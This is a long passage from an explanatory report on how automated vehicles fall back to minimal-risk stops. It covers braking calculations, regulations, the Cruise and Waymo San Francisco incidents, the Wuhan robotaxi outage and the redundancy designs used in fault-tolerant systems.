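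Engineers should judge the vehicle's final choice of stop against the "expected" MRC that the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) proposes, described in the first section. This way, designers gain nothing by leaving out a sensor.

### How hard to brake

ISO says the manoeuvre should stop the vehicle in the safest achievable way, which is not necessarily the fastest. At a constant deceleration *a* from speed *v*, a car takes *v/a* to stop and covers *v²/2a*. At 130 km/h (36.1 m/s), halving the deceleration from 4 to 2 m/s² doubles the stopping time from about 9 to 18 seconds and the distance from about 163 to 326 metres.

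Gentle braking mainly benefits the traffic behind. The last column shows how much of the gap to the car ahead a following driver uses up, assuming that driver is travelling at the same speed, takes 2.5 seconds to start braking, and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared.

| Deceleration (m/s²) | Stopping distance | Stopping time | Gap used up by the car behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 326 m | 18 s | 9 m |
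| 4 | 163 m | 9 s | 38 m |
| 8 (emergency braking) | 81 m | 4.5 s | 117 m |

A driver following one second behind has a gap of 36 metres. If the automated car brakes at 2 metres per second squared, the driver avoids hitting it, with room to spare. If it brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the driver hits it lightly, at a speed difference of about 8 km/h. Emergency braking would cause a severe collision.

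But gentle braking only works if the car can control its path for the whole 18 seconds. Over 326 metres, another vehicle may cut in or a queue may appear around a bend. ISO specifies that the normal collision-avoidance functions keep running during the manoeuvre, so a car with working forward sensors can begin gently and brake harder if it detects an obstacle.

A car that has lost its forward sensors has to rely on what they last detected. If that was 200 metres of clear road, the car must brake at 3.3 metres per second squared or more to stop within that distance, and it can't tell whether anything has since moved into the space. Good forward sensing therefore also protects the traffic behind, because it lets the car brake gently.

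A car can keep most of the benefit of gentle braking by slowing in two stages. If it brakes at 2 metres per second squared for the first 3 seconds and at 4 after that, it stops in about 213 metres and 10.5 seconds. The car behind closes the gap by only about 11 metres, almost as little as with gentle braking all the way. Gentle braking helps most in the seconds before the driver behind reacts, because most of the danger comes from that delay.

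The calculation assumes that the driver notices gentle braking as quickly as hard braking, which may be too optimistic. If the hazard lights get the driver to react one second sooner, constant braking at 4 metres per second squared uses up about 14 metres of the gap instead of 38. The European Commission requires the vehicle to tell its occupants that it is going to stop and to signal this to other road users, for example with hazard lights. The vehicle must signal a major failure as soon as it detects one.

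### The main driving system or a separate one

Engineers disagree about which part of the vehicle should make the stop. The ISO standard defines the manoeuvre as a function of the main driving system and rules out a dedicated system for it. Brettin and colleagues argue for a dedicated system, at least in vehicles that people remotely drive or assist. They cite a design by Ackermann that separates the manoeuvre from the main system, as in the Safe Halt example from the first section.

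The main system usually has the best sensors and the most complete view of traffic, so it can choose among more stops. It has also been tracking nearby vehicles for some time, whereas a separate system with one radar may have little data on a car approaching from behind. If a planned end to the trip or a fault that doesn't affect the main computer triggers the stop, the main system will probably make the better one.

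The main driving system is a weaker choice for making the stop when it is the source of the problem. A computer that has crashed cannot plan a stop, and software that has misread the road may plan a bad one. A separate system that only makes stops has a much smaller job, since it never has to overtake or turn left at a junction. Engineers can test it more thoroughly and build it with sensors and software different from the main system's.

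Suppose the main system fails to complete 1 in 100 of the stops it needs to make, and the separate system fails 1 in 20. If these failures are independent, both systems fail in 1 case in 2,000. But if a tenth of the main system's failures come from a power supply that both systems share, both fail in about 1 case in 690, almost three times as often. Sharing steering motors or brakes also makes joint failures more likely, and a second computer adds less protection if it depends on the same wiring as the first.

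Safe Halt also depends on the main software because it follows an emergency path that this software prepared before it failed. At 130 km/h, a path that is half a second old starts 18 metres behind the car. If the main software had mistaken the shoulder for a lane, the path would contain the same mistake. Safe Halt could still brake for a parked lorry, but it may not detect that the path is wrong.

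The vehicle also needs a component that decides when the separate system should take over. Reacting too slowly leaves a faulty system in control, while reacting too readily replaces a capable system with a simpler one and causes an unnecessary stop. A separate system can still be worthwhile despite these objections, but they limit how much safety a designer can claim for it. A sensible arrangement is for the main system to make the stop whenever it can show that it is working, with the separate system ready to take over.

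SAE International treats a stop made by a vehicle function outside the automation as failure mitigation. A separate system that selects a good stopping place might therefore not count as reaching a minimal risk condition unless the manufacturer classes it as part of the automation. Brettin and colleagues avoid this problem by accepting any system that can reach the condition.

### Vehicles driven or helped from a distance

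Remote operators support automated vehicles in two main ways. In *remote assistance*, a person gives information or advice, such as a suggested path, while the automation keeps driving. In *remote driving*, the person steers and brakes over a radio link. Companies often present remote support as a way to get a vehicle through places its automation can't handle.

Brettin and colleagues use a construction site to show where this goes wrong. The automated vehicle reaches the site, which is outside its ODD, and calls a remote operator. If the connection drops while the operator is guiding it between the barriers, the automation would have to make an emergency stop in a place it wasn't designed to handle. The vehicle might hit a worker, or brake so hard that someone runs into it from behind.

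Better radio equipment makes connection failures less frequent but can't eliminate them. A company can fit two modems on different networks, but it doesn't control the phone masts or how many other people are using them. Brettin and colleagues therefore argue that remote operation should be allowed only where the vehicle can make its own minimal-risk stop without the connection.

They define a separate ODD for remote operation on this basis. This ODD can extend beyond the automation's, because stopping safely in a construction site is easier than driving through it. It ends where the vehicle's dedicated stopping system can no longer stop it safely. At that boundary, the operator can hand control back to the automation if conditions are suitable, or the vehicle can stop while its fallback still works.

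This means engineers can argue that the vehicle is safe by showing that it can handle losing the connection, without having to prove that the connection will hold. Brettin and colleagues say the connection could then go through ordinary quality management instead of the strict integrity ratings that car makers use for safety-critical parts, which would be hard to assign to a public phone network. Coverage would still matter for keeping the service running.

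However, remote operators can't take the vehicle everywhere. The stopping system has to recognise barriers, workers and temporary lanes well enough to avoid them, and these may be what the automation had already failed to handle. Brettin and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave open exceptions for emergencies, such as rescuing people in a natural disaster, when driving without a working fallback might be less dangerous than staying put.

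When a remotely driven vehicle loses its connection, braking in a straight line is simpler, but in the simulations from the first section, a rear-end collision was likely even when the vehicle braked no harder than a person normally would.

The earlier calculation for the driver behind shows how this can happen. At 50 km/h, a one-second gap is only 14 metres. If the vehicle in front brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the driver behind needs a gap of about 27 metres. At 2 metres per second squared, the driver needs 9 metres and can stop in time. The result depends heavily on the assumed gap, reaction time and deceleration, and it does not rule out slow braking on a quiet road. BSI Flex 1886, a British standard on remote operation, similarly treats stopping in a straight line as unlikely to be low-risk in many situations. It requires the vehicle to have enough self-driving ability on board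 to stop safely when the remote link fails.

Another proposal, the free corridor, keeps enough clear space ahead of the vehicle for it to brake to a stop. At 30 km/h, with half a second to detect the lost connection and braking at 4 metres per second squared, the corridor has to be about 13 metres long. This protects people in front of the vehicle but not the driver behind.

Adding ordinary driver assistance, such as lane keeping, doesn't solve the problem either. It was designed for a person to supervise, and that person can't do so once the connection is lost.

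Under the 2022 EU rules, a remote intervention operator can confirm a manoeuvre that the stopped vehicle proposes or request a minimal-risk stop, but cannot drive the vehicle. Germany now allows remotely driven vehicles and requires them to have a function for minimal-risk stops, but Brettin and colleagues note that its regulation does not specify in detail how that function should work.

### What the EU requires

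The European Commission's 2022 regulation covers fully automated vehicles in defined areas, on fixed routes between hubs, and in automated valet parking. It requires a minimal-risk stop when the vehicle reaches the limits of its ODD or when a failure prevents it from driving. After a traffic accident, the automation must aim to stop the vehicle and reach an MRC.

During the manoeuvre, the vehicle must aim to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared, though it may brake harder after a severe failure. It must stop "in the safest possible place", taking account of traffic and the road. The regulation does not rank lanes, shoulders and exits, so the manufacturer has to justify the choice.

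Even the safest possible place to stop may be dangerous. A separate requirement partly addresses this by making the manufacturer show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The regulation defines this as no more overall risk than a manually driven vehicle would pose in a comparable service and situation. A vehicle that sometimes stops in a live lane could meet this standard if it does so rarely enough, even though each such stop is dangerous.

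Passengers also limit how hard a vehicle should brake. Unless traffic rules say otherwise, vehicles with standing or unbelted passengers must keep their combined horizontal acceleration at or below 2.4 metres per second squared in normal driving. From 50 km/h, a shuttle braking at this limit would need about 40 metres to stop, compared with 24 metres at 4 metres per second squared. The regulation allows a vehicle to exceed the limit when an emergency justifies it, so designers have to weigh injuries from falls inside the shuttle against the danger outside.

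The vehicle must record when it starts a minimal-risk manoeuvre and when it reaches the minimal-risk condition. Investigators can use these records to see how long the manoeuvre took and to find cases where the vehicle did not complete it. Before the vehicle drives on, the automation's self-checks or an operator must confirm that the cause of the stop is gone.

### The UN's "mitigated risk condition"

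The UN's new Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The UN's vehicle-regulation forum approved the text in June 2026, and the United Nations (2026) notified the participating countries of the draft on 30 July. The regulation becomes law unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, so the earliest it can take effect is the end of January 2027.

Its fallback clauses specify when a vehicle must reach a *mitigated risk condition* but leave that end state largely unspecified. The proposed guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs gives four examples of stopping places: in the vehicle's lane, on the shoulder, off the highway after taking an exit, or in the nearest parking spot. The process is expected to vary with the situation and the system's capabilities.

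Drafters were still replacing the older vocabulary in May, when they changed "minimal risk manoeuvre" to "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in a table in one annex, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The new name fits the open-ended clauses better. To call a condition "minimal risk", a manufacturer should be able to show that no other reachable condition had less risk. "Mitigated" only implies that the stop reduced the risk, which is a weaker standard on its own because almost any stop reduces some risk compared with continuing to drive blind. Most of the protection therefore has to come from the general requirement that the system pose no unreasonable risk, and from the manufacturer's evidence that the system meets it.

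Experts have also disagreed about whether the standard depends on having a person on board. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), an April proposal, seeks to correct draft guidance that implied a lower standard for some systems. Under SAE's wording, every system that leaves its ODD must aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules, whether or not it relies on a person to take over. ISO, by contrast, accepts that a vehicle may break traffic rules during the manoeuvre if this minimises risk, for example by stopping in its lane. The two positions are compatible if "aim" allows for cases where a vehicle cannot reach a lawful place to stop.

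The British paper from September lists further open questions, including how to define the condition and assess its risk, and what the vehicle must do after reaching it. Other proposals, from Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road-safety group, cover handing control to a driver. If the driver isn't ready when the available time runs out, the vehicle would have to fall back to a mitigated risk condition. Under the lane-keeping rules, that time is at least 10 seconds. If there is too little time for a handover, the vehicle would start the fallback without attempting one. A second British paper suggests possible new requirements for what a vehicle does when it expects remote support and doesn't get it.

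China's rule is more specific. Its mandatory standard GB 44721:2026, published on 30 July 2026, requires a Level 3 system to be able to change lanes during a minimal-risk manoeuvre if the user fails to take over, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. A manufacturer whose car can only brake in its own lane would have to add the sensing and steering control for a lane change, whereas under the UN text it could try to argue that stopping in the lane was safe enough.

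## Automatic stops that injured people or blocked roads

A fallback can hurt people when a vehicle misjudges what has just happened around it. It can also do harm when hundreds of vehicles stop in the same streets on the same evening, even if each stop is sensible on its own. San Francisco has had a well-documented case of each: an October 2023 crash involving a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, and a December 2025 mass stoppage of robotaxis from Alphabet's Waymo.

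### The Cruise crash, second by second

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the Cruise crash from two investigation reports that the company commissioned. At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan pulled away side by side from a traffic light. A pedestrian was crossing ahead of them against the signal. She had cleared the Cruise car's lane when oncoming traffic forced her to stop in front of the Nissan.

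| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 35 km/h |
| −2.0 | The Cruise car's software loses continuous track of her |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane about 6.5 metres ahead. Braking now would avoid contact |
| −0.25 | The software sends braking and steering commands |
| 0 | The car hits her at about 30 km/h, and the software classes this as a side impact |
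| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | The car moves off to pull over, dragging her underneath |
| 3.8 | The left front wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's motion |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car while it is still moving |
| 5.8 | The software detects the wheel slip and begins to slow the car |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

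The car stood still for about 0.05 seconds, too briefly for anyone to intervene, then dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 12 km/h. It might have gone on for 100 feet if the spinning wheel had not triggered a separate fault response.

The investigators found no hardware or software failure, so a check of the car's brakes, steering and sensors would probably have found nothing wrong. The software chose the wrong fallback because its information about the scene was wrong. After a collision, it could keep the car stationary or pull it over, depending on the type of collision it detected. It classified the collision using what it had been tracking just before the impact. But the car's bodywork blocked the lidar's view of much of the area where the pedestrian was, and the software had largely lost track of her. It therefore responded as if to a side impact, by moving the car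 to clear the lane. A mapping error also contributed to the decision to move.

The car had plenty of evidence against this choice. A side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout. The software had tracked her until another car hit her a few feet away, and it had braked because it classed the unidentified object ahead as a possible person. Koopman argues that these clues should at least have made the car wait for approval from remote staff before moving again.

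Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023. According to *ODI Resume* (2025), the closing note of an investigation by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, Cruise said that the car would have remained stationary with the updated software. The recall addressed only behaviour after a collision, not the late braking, although Koopman's timeline suggests that faster braking could have prevented the car from hitting the pedestrian. NHTSA closed the case in January 2025, after Cruise had gone out of business.

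Cruise's staff also responded poorly. Remote staff had seen and heard the collision, but Koopman found no sign that they or anyone else at Cruise called the emergency services, and it was a bystander who called. Cruise first logged the crash as minor, then did not volunteer to several regulators that its car had dragged the pedestrian. California suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October.

### Staying put or clearing the lane

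At 1.78 seconds, the Cruise car was already stopped, and that stop could have served as its minimal risk condition (MRC). The car then tried to pull over to a better stopping place, which is usually worthwhile. Koopman suggests that Cruise may also have been reacting to criticism of earlier incidents in which its cars stopped and blocked traffic.

After a collision, a car may have less information about its surroundings than at any other time. Koopman proposes that a car should not move until the position of every nearby pedestrian and cyclist is unambiguous, including anyone who could be underneath it. The Cruise car moved because its software had not recognised a reason to stay. Koopman's rule would have kept it still until the software had established that moving was safe.

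A rough calculation with invented numbers supports waiting, at least briefly. Suppose that standing in the lane carries a risk of 10 per hour, on the arbitrary scale from the previous section, and that dragging a trapped person counts as 100. Waiting 30 seconds for a remote operator to look at the cameras then adds about 0.08 to the risk, so it is worth doing if the chance that someone is trapped is above about 1 in 1,200. The chance is far higher than that after a car has hit something its software classifies as a possible person. On a fast road where standing still is ten times as dangerous, the threshold is still only about 1 in 120.

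The argument for waiting depends on the operator answering quickly. If the operator takes 40 minutes, the harm from waiting is 6.7 even on the slower road, and waiting is worthwhile only if the chance that someone is trapped exceeds about 1 in 15. Cruise's staff connected within five seconds, but two years later Waymo's staff could not keep up.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights in the area went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also sends remote staff a request to confirm that it can proceed, and waits for their answer.

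Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services. The cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., they began sending far more confirmation requests than usual and answers slowed, so some cars waited at dark junctions. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m. and hurried to park its cars or return them to its depots.

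Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without help. Waymo says that more than 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself, and that some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Waymo also says, in a blog post from the days after the blackout, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

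Those figures suggest that the cars could usually handle a dark junction. Waymo has not published how long the stops lasted or where they happened, so the figures don't show how much traffic the others held up. The 96% would include a car that blocked a junction for 40 minutes and then drove off.

City records give some idea of the harm. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written on behalf of the city's emergency services as well, lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with 6 on the previous Saturday. Three of them directly affected the fire department:

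- At 2:20 p.m., the first crew to reach the burning substation found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to spend time moving it.
- At 5:14 p.m., an ambulance set out on a call and met a disabled Waymo car on the way. It arrived 40 minutes late.
- At 5:32 p.m., the city sent crews to another fire and warned robotaxi companies to avoid the area. A Waymo car then blocked one of the fire engines. A dispatcher trying to have it removed was still on hold 21 minutes after the warning.

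Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes. Immobilised cars also blocked buses and trams in at least seven incidents, delaying one by 41 minutes.

Waymo knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved by hand, but SFMTA found at least four such incidents. SFMTA thinks its records understate the problem because staff were too busy to report everything. It also says it can't fully separate the effects of the stalled cars from those of the blackout. Dispatchers received about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day, and the large majority of the calls were unrelated to driverless cars.

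Reports to the city peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. Suspending rides stops new trips but leaves the cars on the street, and those returning to a depot may have had to pass more dark signals on the way. The blackout had also disrupted some of Waymo's own facilities where the cars could go, and the company had begun recalling cars at about 3 p.m. for that reason.

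### What the critics said

Some experts initially suspected that the blackout had cut the cars' mobile connection to remote staff, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). In its filing, Waymo instead blamed the number of requests. The cause matters for design because a second phone network would help with a lost connection but not with a shortage of staff to answer requests.

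Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". Each car did behave as its designers intended, but the designers had also decided how often a car should ask for help. Waymo acknowledges that it set its confirmation rules cautiously early on, when it had fewer cars, and that it still had to adapt them to its current scale.

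In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith questions whether the wait was an acceptable fallback. Smith wants SAE International to set a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition (MRC). Smith also argues that a car that pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not may deserve to be classed as Level 3.

ISO's standard leaves the same gap, because its requirements for a minimal-risk stop do not necessarily apply to a car that is only pausing at a junction. A designer could close the gap with a time limit. If the car got no answer within, say, 60 seconds, it would have to treat that as a fault and look for a better place to wait.

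Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. In such a jam, remote staff may need to free the cars in a particular order, which is hard if their system handles each car's request separately.

### How the queue of requests grows

The cars coped for hours, until they were sending requests faster than remote staff could answer them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff can answer 40 requests a minute. On a normal day the fleet sends 30 a minute, and each car gets an answer almost at once. During a blackout it sends 100 a minute, so 60 more cars are left waiting every minute. After 10 minutes, 600 cars are in the queue, and a car that joins it waits 15 minutes for an answer.

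The backlog cannot grow forever, because a waiting car sends no new requests. But by the time this slows the growth, much of the fleet has stopped. Waiting cars also hold up traffic, which can cause other cars to need help.

Hiring more staff is often not enough by itself. The table shows what happens to the same invented queue under different remedies.

| Remedy | Requests per minute | Answers per minute | Change in the queue per minute |
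|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 40 | 60 more cars |
| Twice as many staff | 100 | 80 | 20 more cars |
| Half as many requests | 50 | 40 | 10 more cars |
| Both | 50 | 80 | 30 fewer cars |

With both remedies, the staff would clear a backlog of 600 requests in 20 minutes. They can also answer the most urgent requests first. The average wait stays the same, but a car blocking a fire engine could get an answer in seconds instead of 15 minutes.

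Waymo's actual figures are mostly unknown. The Voice of San Francisco, covering a city hearing in March 2026, reported that the company had about 70 remote assistants across Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. If all of them had worked only on the blackout, each would have had about 12 of the 829 cars. Waymo also ran services in other cities, so there were probably more cars per assistant than that.

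Waymo has since tried to reduce the number of requests. It can now mark an area as having a blackout, so that cars there don't need to send a request about every dark signal. A sudden rise in these requests also triggers an internal alert. SFCTA, the city's transport-planning authority, reports that Waymo also gave its hotline staff more training and introduced a system to prioritize urgent problems.

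Fewer requests also mean fewer human checks. During the blackout, police directed traffic by hand at some junctions, where a car that follows the four-way-stop rule may do the wrong thing. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo recalled its robotaxis in November 2026, partly because they had trouble at junctions under manual control. Making the cars more decisive at dark signals is safe only if they can tell when an officer is directing traffic.

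### Flat batteries and flooded streets

The changes after the blackout dealt mainly with dark traffic lights, and the next two mass stoppages in San Francisco had other causes.

On 4 July 2026, unplanned road closures and crowds leaving a fireworks display brought traffic near the Golden Gate Bridge to a standstill. Several Waymo cars ran out of battery power in the jam, and tow trucks had to remove some of them, according to ALT 98.7's *4th Of July Gridlock Causes Self-Driving Cars To Die* (2026). Trock's *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (2026) reports that Waymo staff and the fire department needed several hours to reach and clear the cars. KQED (2026) reports that more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for the event.

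An electric robotaxi standing in traffic uses little energy for propulsion, but its computers, sensors and air conditioning keep running. In an invented example, a car with 12 kilowatt-hours left, whose equipment draws 3 kilowatts, can stand for four hours before its battery is empty. If it needs 4 kilowatt-hours to drive to a charger, it has to leave after 2 hours and 40 minutes, and in gridlock it may not be able to. The operator therefore has to withdraw cars with low batteries before the crowd starts to leave. A car with a flat battery is harder to deal with than one waiting for remote guidance, because remote staff can no longer get it to move.

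Stopping was easier to justify on 18 November 2026, when heavy rain flooded parts of the city. A Waymo car stopped in front of water spouting from manholes on Oak Street and blocked one of the few passable lanes, according to *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026). A car that can't judge the depth of water shouldn't drive into it. The same morning, firefighters rescued two people stranded in their cars in floodwater elsewhere in the city. But the stopped Waymo car blocked the shallowest route for drivers who could have used it.

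Another passenger reported spending an hour and a half in a Waymo car that pulled over more than ten times when it encountered flooded streets. The passenger could no longer reach the company's support line and guessed that too many others were calling. Each stop may have been reasonable, but the car kept resuming a trip it was unlikely to finish. A limit on stops per trip could have made it end the journey somewhere safe.

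Waymo paused its service at about 11 a.m. and said that it had followed the forecast and already reduced its fleet, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* (2026), an entry in a registry of AI incidents. Five days later, on 23 November, it stopped service from 4 a.m., before the next storms and high tides arrived, as ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports. Keeping the cars at the depot avoids having to find hundreds of safe stopping places in a flooded city. It also removes transport when people may need it, though in this case the city had asked them to avoid nonessential travel.

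### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis stopped in the road in Wuhan, China. They belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu. Police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The trouble seems to have come from a system that the cars shared, unlike in San Francisco, where the cars met the same outside conditions.

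*More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (The Next Web, 2026) describes how some cars stopped in the middle lanes of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides. Gioino (2026) reports that passengers were stuck for up to two hours, some of them on overpasses and elevated roads. Police reported no injuries, but videos appeared to show that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the stopped cars (Wang, 2026, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*).

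EVMagz reports that unnamed industry insiders told a Chinese newspaper the stop may have been a built-in safety response. If so, the fallback worked as designed, but the design was inadequate for those roads. If instead the fault disabled the cars' ability to pull over, they lacked a fallback independent of the system that failed. The public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right.

Records of individual breakdowns would not have predicted such an event. In another invented example, 1,000 cars each stop in the road once per 1,000 hours of driving, for 10 minutes each time. If the stops are independent, one car stops per hour on average, and 100 would practically never be stopped at the same moment. But a fault in a shared server or a bad software update can stop 100 in a minute. The operator has to look for such common causes separately, and can limit the damage by updating a small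 part of the fleet at a time or by letting cars finish a pullover without contacting a central system.

### How large the harm has been

The known harm from these mass stops is small compared with that from ordinary road accidents. The sources describe delays, damaged cars and trapped passengers, but no death that investigators have traced to a robotaxi's stop. Robotaxis also seem to crash less than people do. Waymo's researchers compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. They found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Company staff did the comparison, and it predates most of the incidents described here, so it is better evidence about everyday driving than about emergencies.

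Crash rates also leave out the indirect harm stopped cars cause. Crash databases don't record when a patient gets worse because stopped cars made an ambulance 40 minutes late. An average over millions of ordinary miles is also a poor guide to what would happen in an earthquake, when a city needs its roads most and a whole fleet might stop together. SFMTA similarly says the blackout matters mainly as a warning about larger fleets and larger emergencies.

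Suppose, as an invented example, that a city's robotaxis prevent 20 serious injuries a year through better driving. Suppose also that a major disaster strikes once every 50 years, and that roads blocked by stopped robotaxis then cause 200 additional serious injuries, an average of 4 a year. The robotaxis would still prevent more serious injuries than they cause, and emergency plans and better stopping places could reduce the 4 without losing the benefit of better driving.

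### How regulators have responded

China reacted most sharply. After the Wuhan stoppage, it suspended new licences for Level 4 vehicles, stopped robotaxi companies from expanding and told local governments to strengthen their safety reviews, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026).

US regulators have concentrated on emergency services. NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers on 8 July that it had found a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders. Some had blocked ambulances and others had driven into active emergency scenes. NHTSA rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases" and called a car's inability to handle them a functional insufficiency, meaning that the system works as built but isn't good enough for the situation. Koopman describes the Cruise car the same way.

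Texas now requires robotaxi companies to have a licence and an emergency response plan (EMS1, *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*, 2026). California will penalise companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, 2026). The 40-minute ambulance delay during the blackout would exceed that limit, but many harmful delays are shorter. The first crew reached one of that evening's fires in four minutes, and a fire can grow a great deal if the crew takes 30 minutes instead.

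A time limit also gives companies a reason to move a stopped car quickly, and that pressure may have influenced Cruise's design. A rule would be safer if it treated a car that has just hit someone differently from one waiting at a dark traffic light.

SFMTA has asked more broadly for companies to write emergency plans scaled to the size of their fleets, consult the city about them and test them in joint exercises. For this, the city says it needs to know how many stops occur, where, and how long they last. Waymo treats its regular reports of such data as confidential, although it released the blackout totals voluntarily. At the March hearing, it declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars. US senator Markey questioned seven companies, and all of them refused to disclose how often remote staff step in (Markey, 2026). Without that figure and the number of staff on duty, a city can't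 estimate how large an emergency would make the queue of waiting cars grow.

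## Keeping a system working after a fault

A vehicle whose fallback is to stop still has to steer and brake until it stands still, so some of its functions must keep working after a fault. Other systems have to keep running for hours. Both need spare equipment that takes over almost immediately. Lala and Harper (1994), in *Architectural Principles for Safety-Critical Real-Time Applications*, note that an unstable fighter aircraft can go out of control unless its computers supply correct commands every 40 to 100 milliseconds. That leaves no time to diagnose the fault before responding.

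### Self-checking pairs, voting and backups

Engineers build such systems from *channels*, each of which can do the whole job. One arrangement uses two self-checking channels, each with two computers that do the same calculation and compare results. If the results differ, the channel disconnects itself and the other channel takes over, so nobody has to find out which computer was wrong. Lockheed's L-1011 airliner used this arrangement for automatic landings in the 1970s.

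The arrangement survives any single fault that makes the two halves of a channel differ. If a later fault hits the other channel, that channel disconnects too, leaving the system with no output rather than a wrong one. It is worse if both halves of a channel produce the same error, because the comparison then can't detect it.

A three-channel voting system, like the two-out-of-three sensor groups in process plants, needs one fewer computer and prevents a single wrong command from taking effect. In some actuators the voting is done by force, with several inputs driving the actuator together so that two working inputs overpower one that has jammed at its maximum. But after the first fault only two channels remain, and if they disagree, the system can't determine which is right unless a self-test finds the fault.

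Both arrangements depend on preventing a fault in one channel from affecting the others. Each channel needs its own power supply and clock, and the connections between channels must withstand a short circuit. Adding channels without this separation can make the system less reliable, since three computers have about three times as many faults as one.

The Space Shuttle added a dissimilar backup to its four main computers. The main system had to be able to carry out the full mission after any single failure and land safely after any two. But all four computers ran the same software, and the designers worried that one error could stop them all. A fifth computer, with the same hardware, therefore ran separately written software that could bring the vehicle home. The crew had to switch to it by hand.

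### A channel that sends different values to its neighbours

Voting works when a faulty channel sends the same wrong value to everyone, but it can fail when the channel sends different values to different neighbours (a Byzantine fault).

Suppose channel A reads a sensor and sends the value to channels B and C, but its transmitter is weak, so B receives 10 and C receives 20. After B and C exchange what they received, B has a 10 from A and a report from C that A sent 20. B would have the same information if A were healthy and C were faulty, so no rule can give B the right answer in both cases.

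A fourth channel, D, solves the problem. If D also receives 10, after the exchange B, C and D each hold two 10s and one 20, and all three choose 10. If A had sent three different values, the other channels would still hold the same three numbers and could apply the same rule, such as taking the middle one. The channels might still agree on a wrong value, so critical systems also need several sensors.

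A system that must tolerate *f* such faults at once needs 3*f* + 1 separate units, 2*f* + 1 independent paths between them and *f* + 1 rounds of exchange, and the units' clocks must stay synchronized. For one fault, that means four units and two rounds. The fourth unit doesn't have to be a full computer. Lala and Harper describe three-computer systems that met the rule by adding simple devices to relay the data.

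One such fault stopped a Shuttle countdown. NASA's *Test Stories* describes how, on 13 May 2008, one of the four main computers began to disagree with the others. Three seconds later a second one disagreed with all the rest, and during troubleshooting the remaining two also disagreed with each other. None of the four computers was faulty. A cracked diode in a unit that fed them data had weakened some of the signals, and the computers' receivers differed slightly in how weak a signal they could detect.

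Four computers were enough to survive this, but the Shuttle's fault-handling software was not properly designed for it. Fourteen years earlier, Lala and Harper had pointed out that the Shuttle used the two-round exchange only for inputs its designers considered critical, although the theory requires it for every input.

A similar fault appeared in tests of TTP/C, a data network developed for cars that steer and brake electronically. When researchers bombarded one of its chips with radiation, the chip sometimes sent messages slightly too early. Units with fast clocks accepted these messages and units with slow clocks rejected them, so the network split into two groups that stopped communicating. Later chips have better protection.

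| Arrangement | Survives | Defeated by |
|---|---|---|
| Two self-checking channels | One fault that makes the halves of a channel differ | The same mistake in both halves, or a failed changeover |
| Three channels with voting | One channel that is silent or wrong in the same way to everyone | A channel that sends different values to its neighbours |
| Four channels with two rounds of exchange | One channel that misbehaves in any way at all | Some pairs of simultaneous faults |
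| Main system with a dissimilar backup | A design error in the main system only | Wrong data that reaches both, or a switch made too late |

### How long the remaining channel must last

The number of spares a system needs depends on how long it has to run after the first fault. If a channel fails at a constant rate λ, the chance of losing it within time *t* is 1 − e<sup>−λ*t*</sup> (*Simplicity to Control Complexity*, University of Illinois lecture slides), which is almost exactly λ*t* for short times. The table assumes one remaining channel with a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about once in 11 years.

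| Fallback | Time | Chance of losing the last channel |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | 30 seconds | 8 × 10⁻⁸ |
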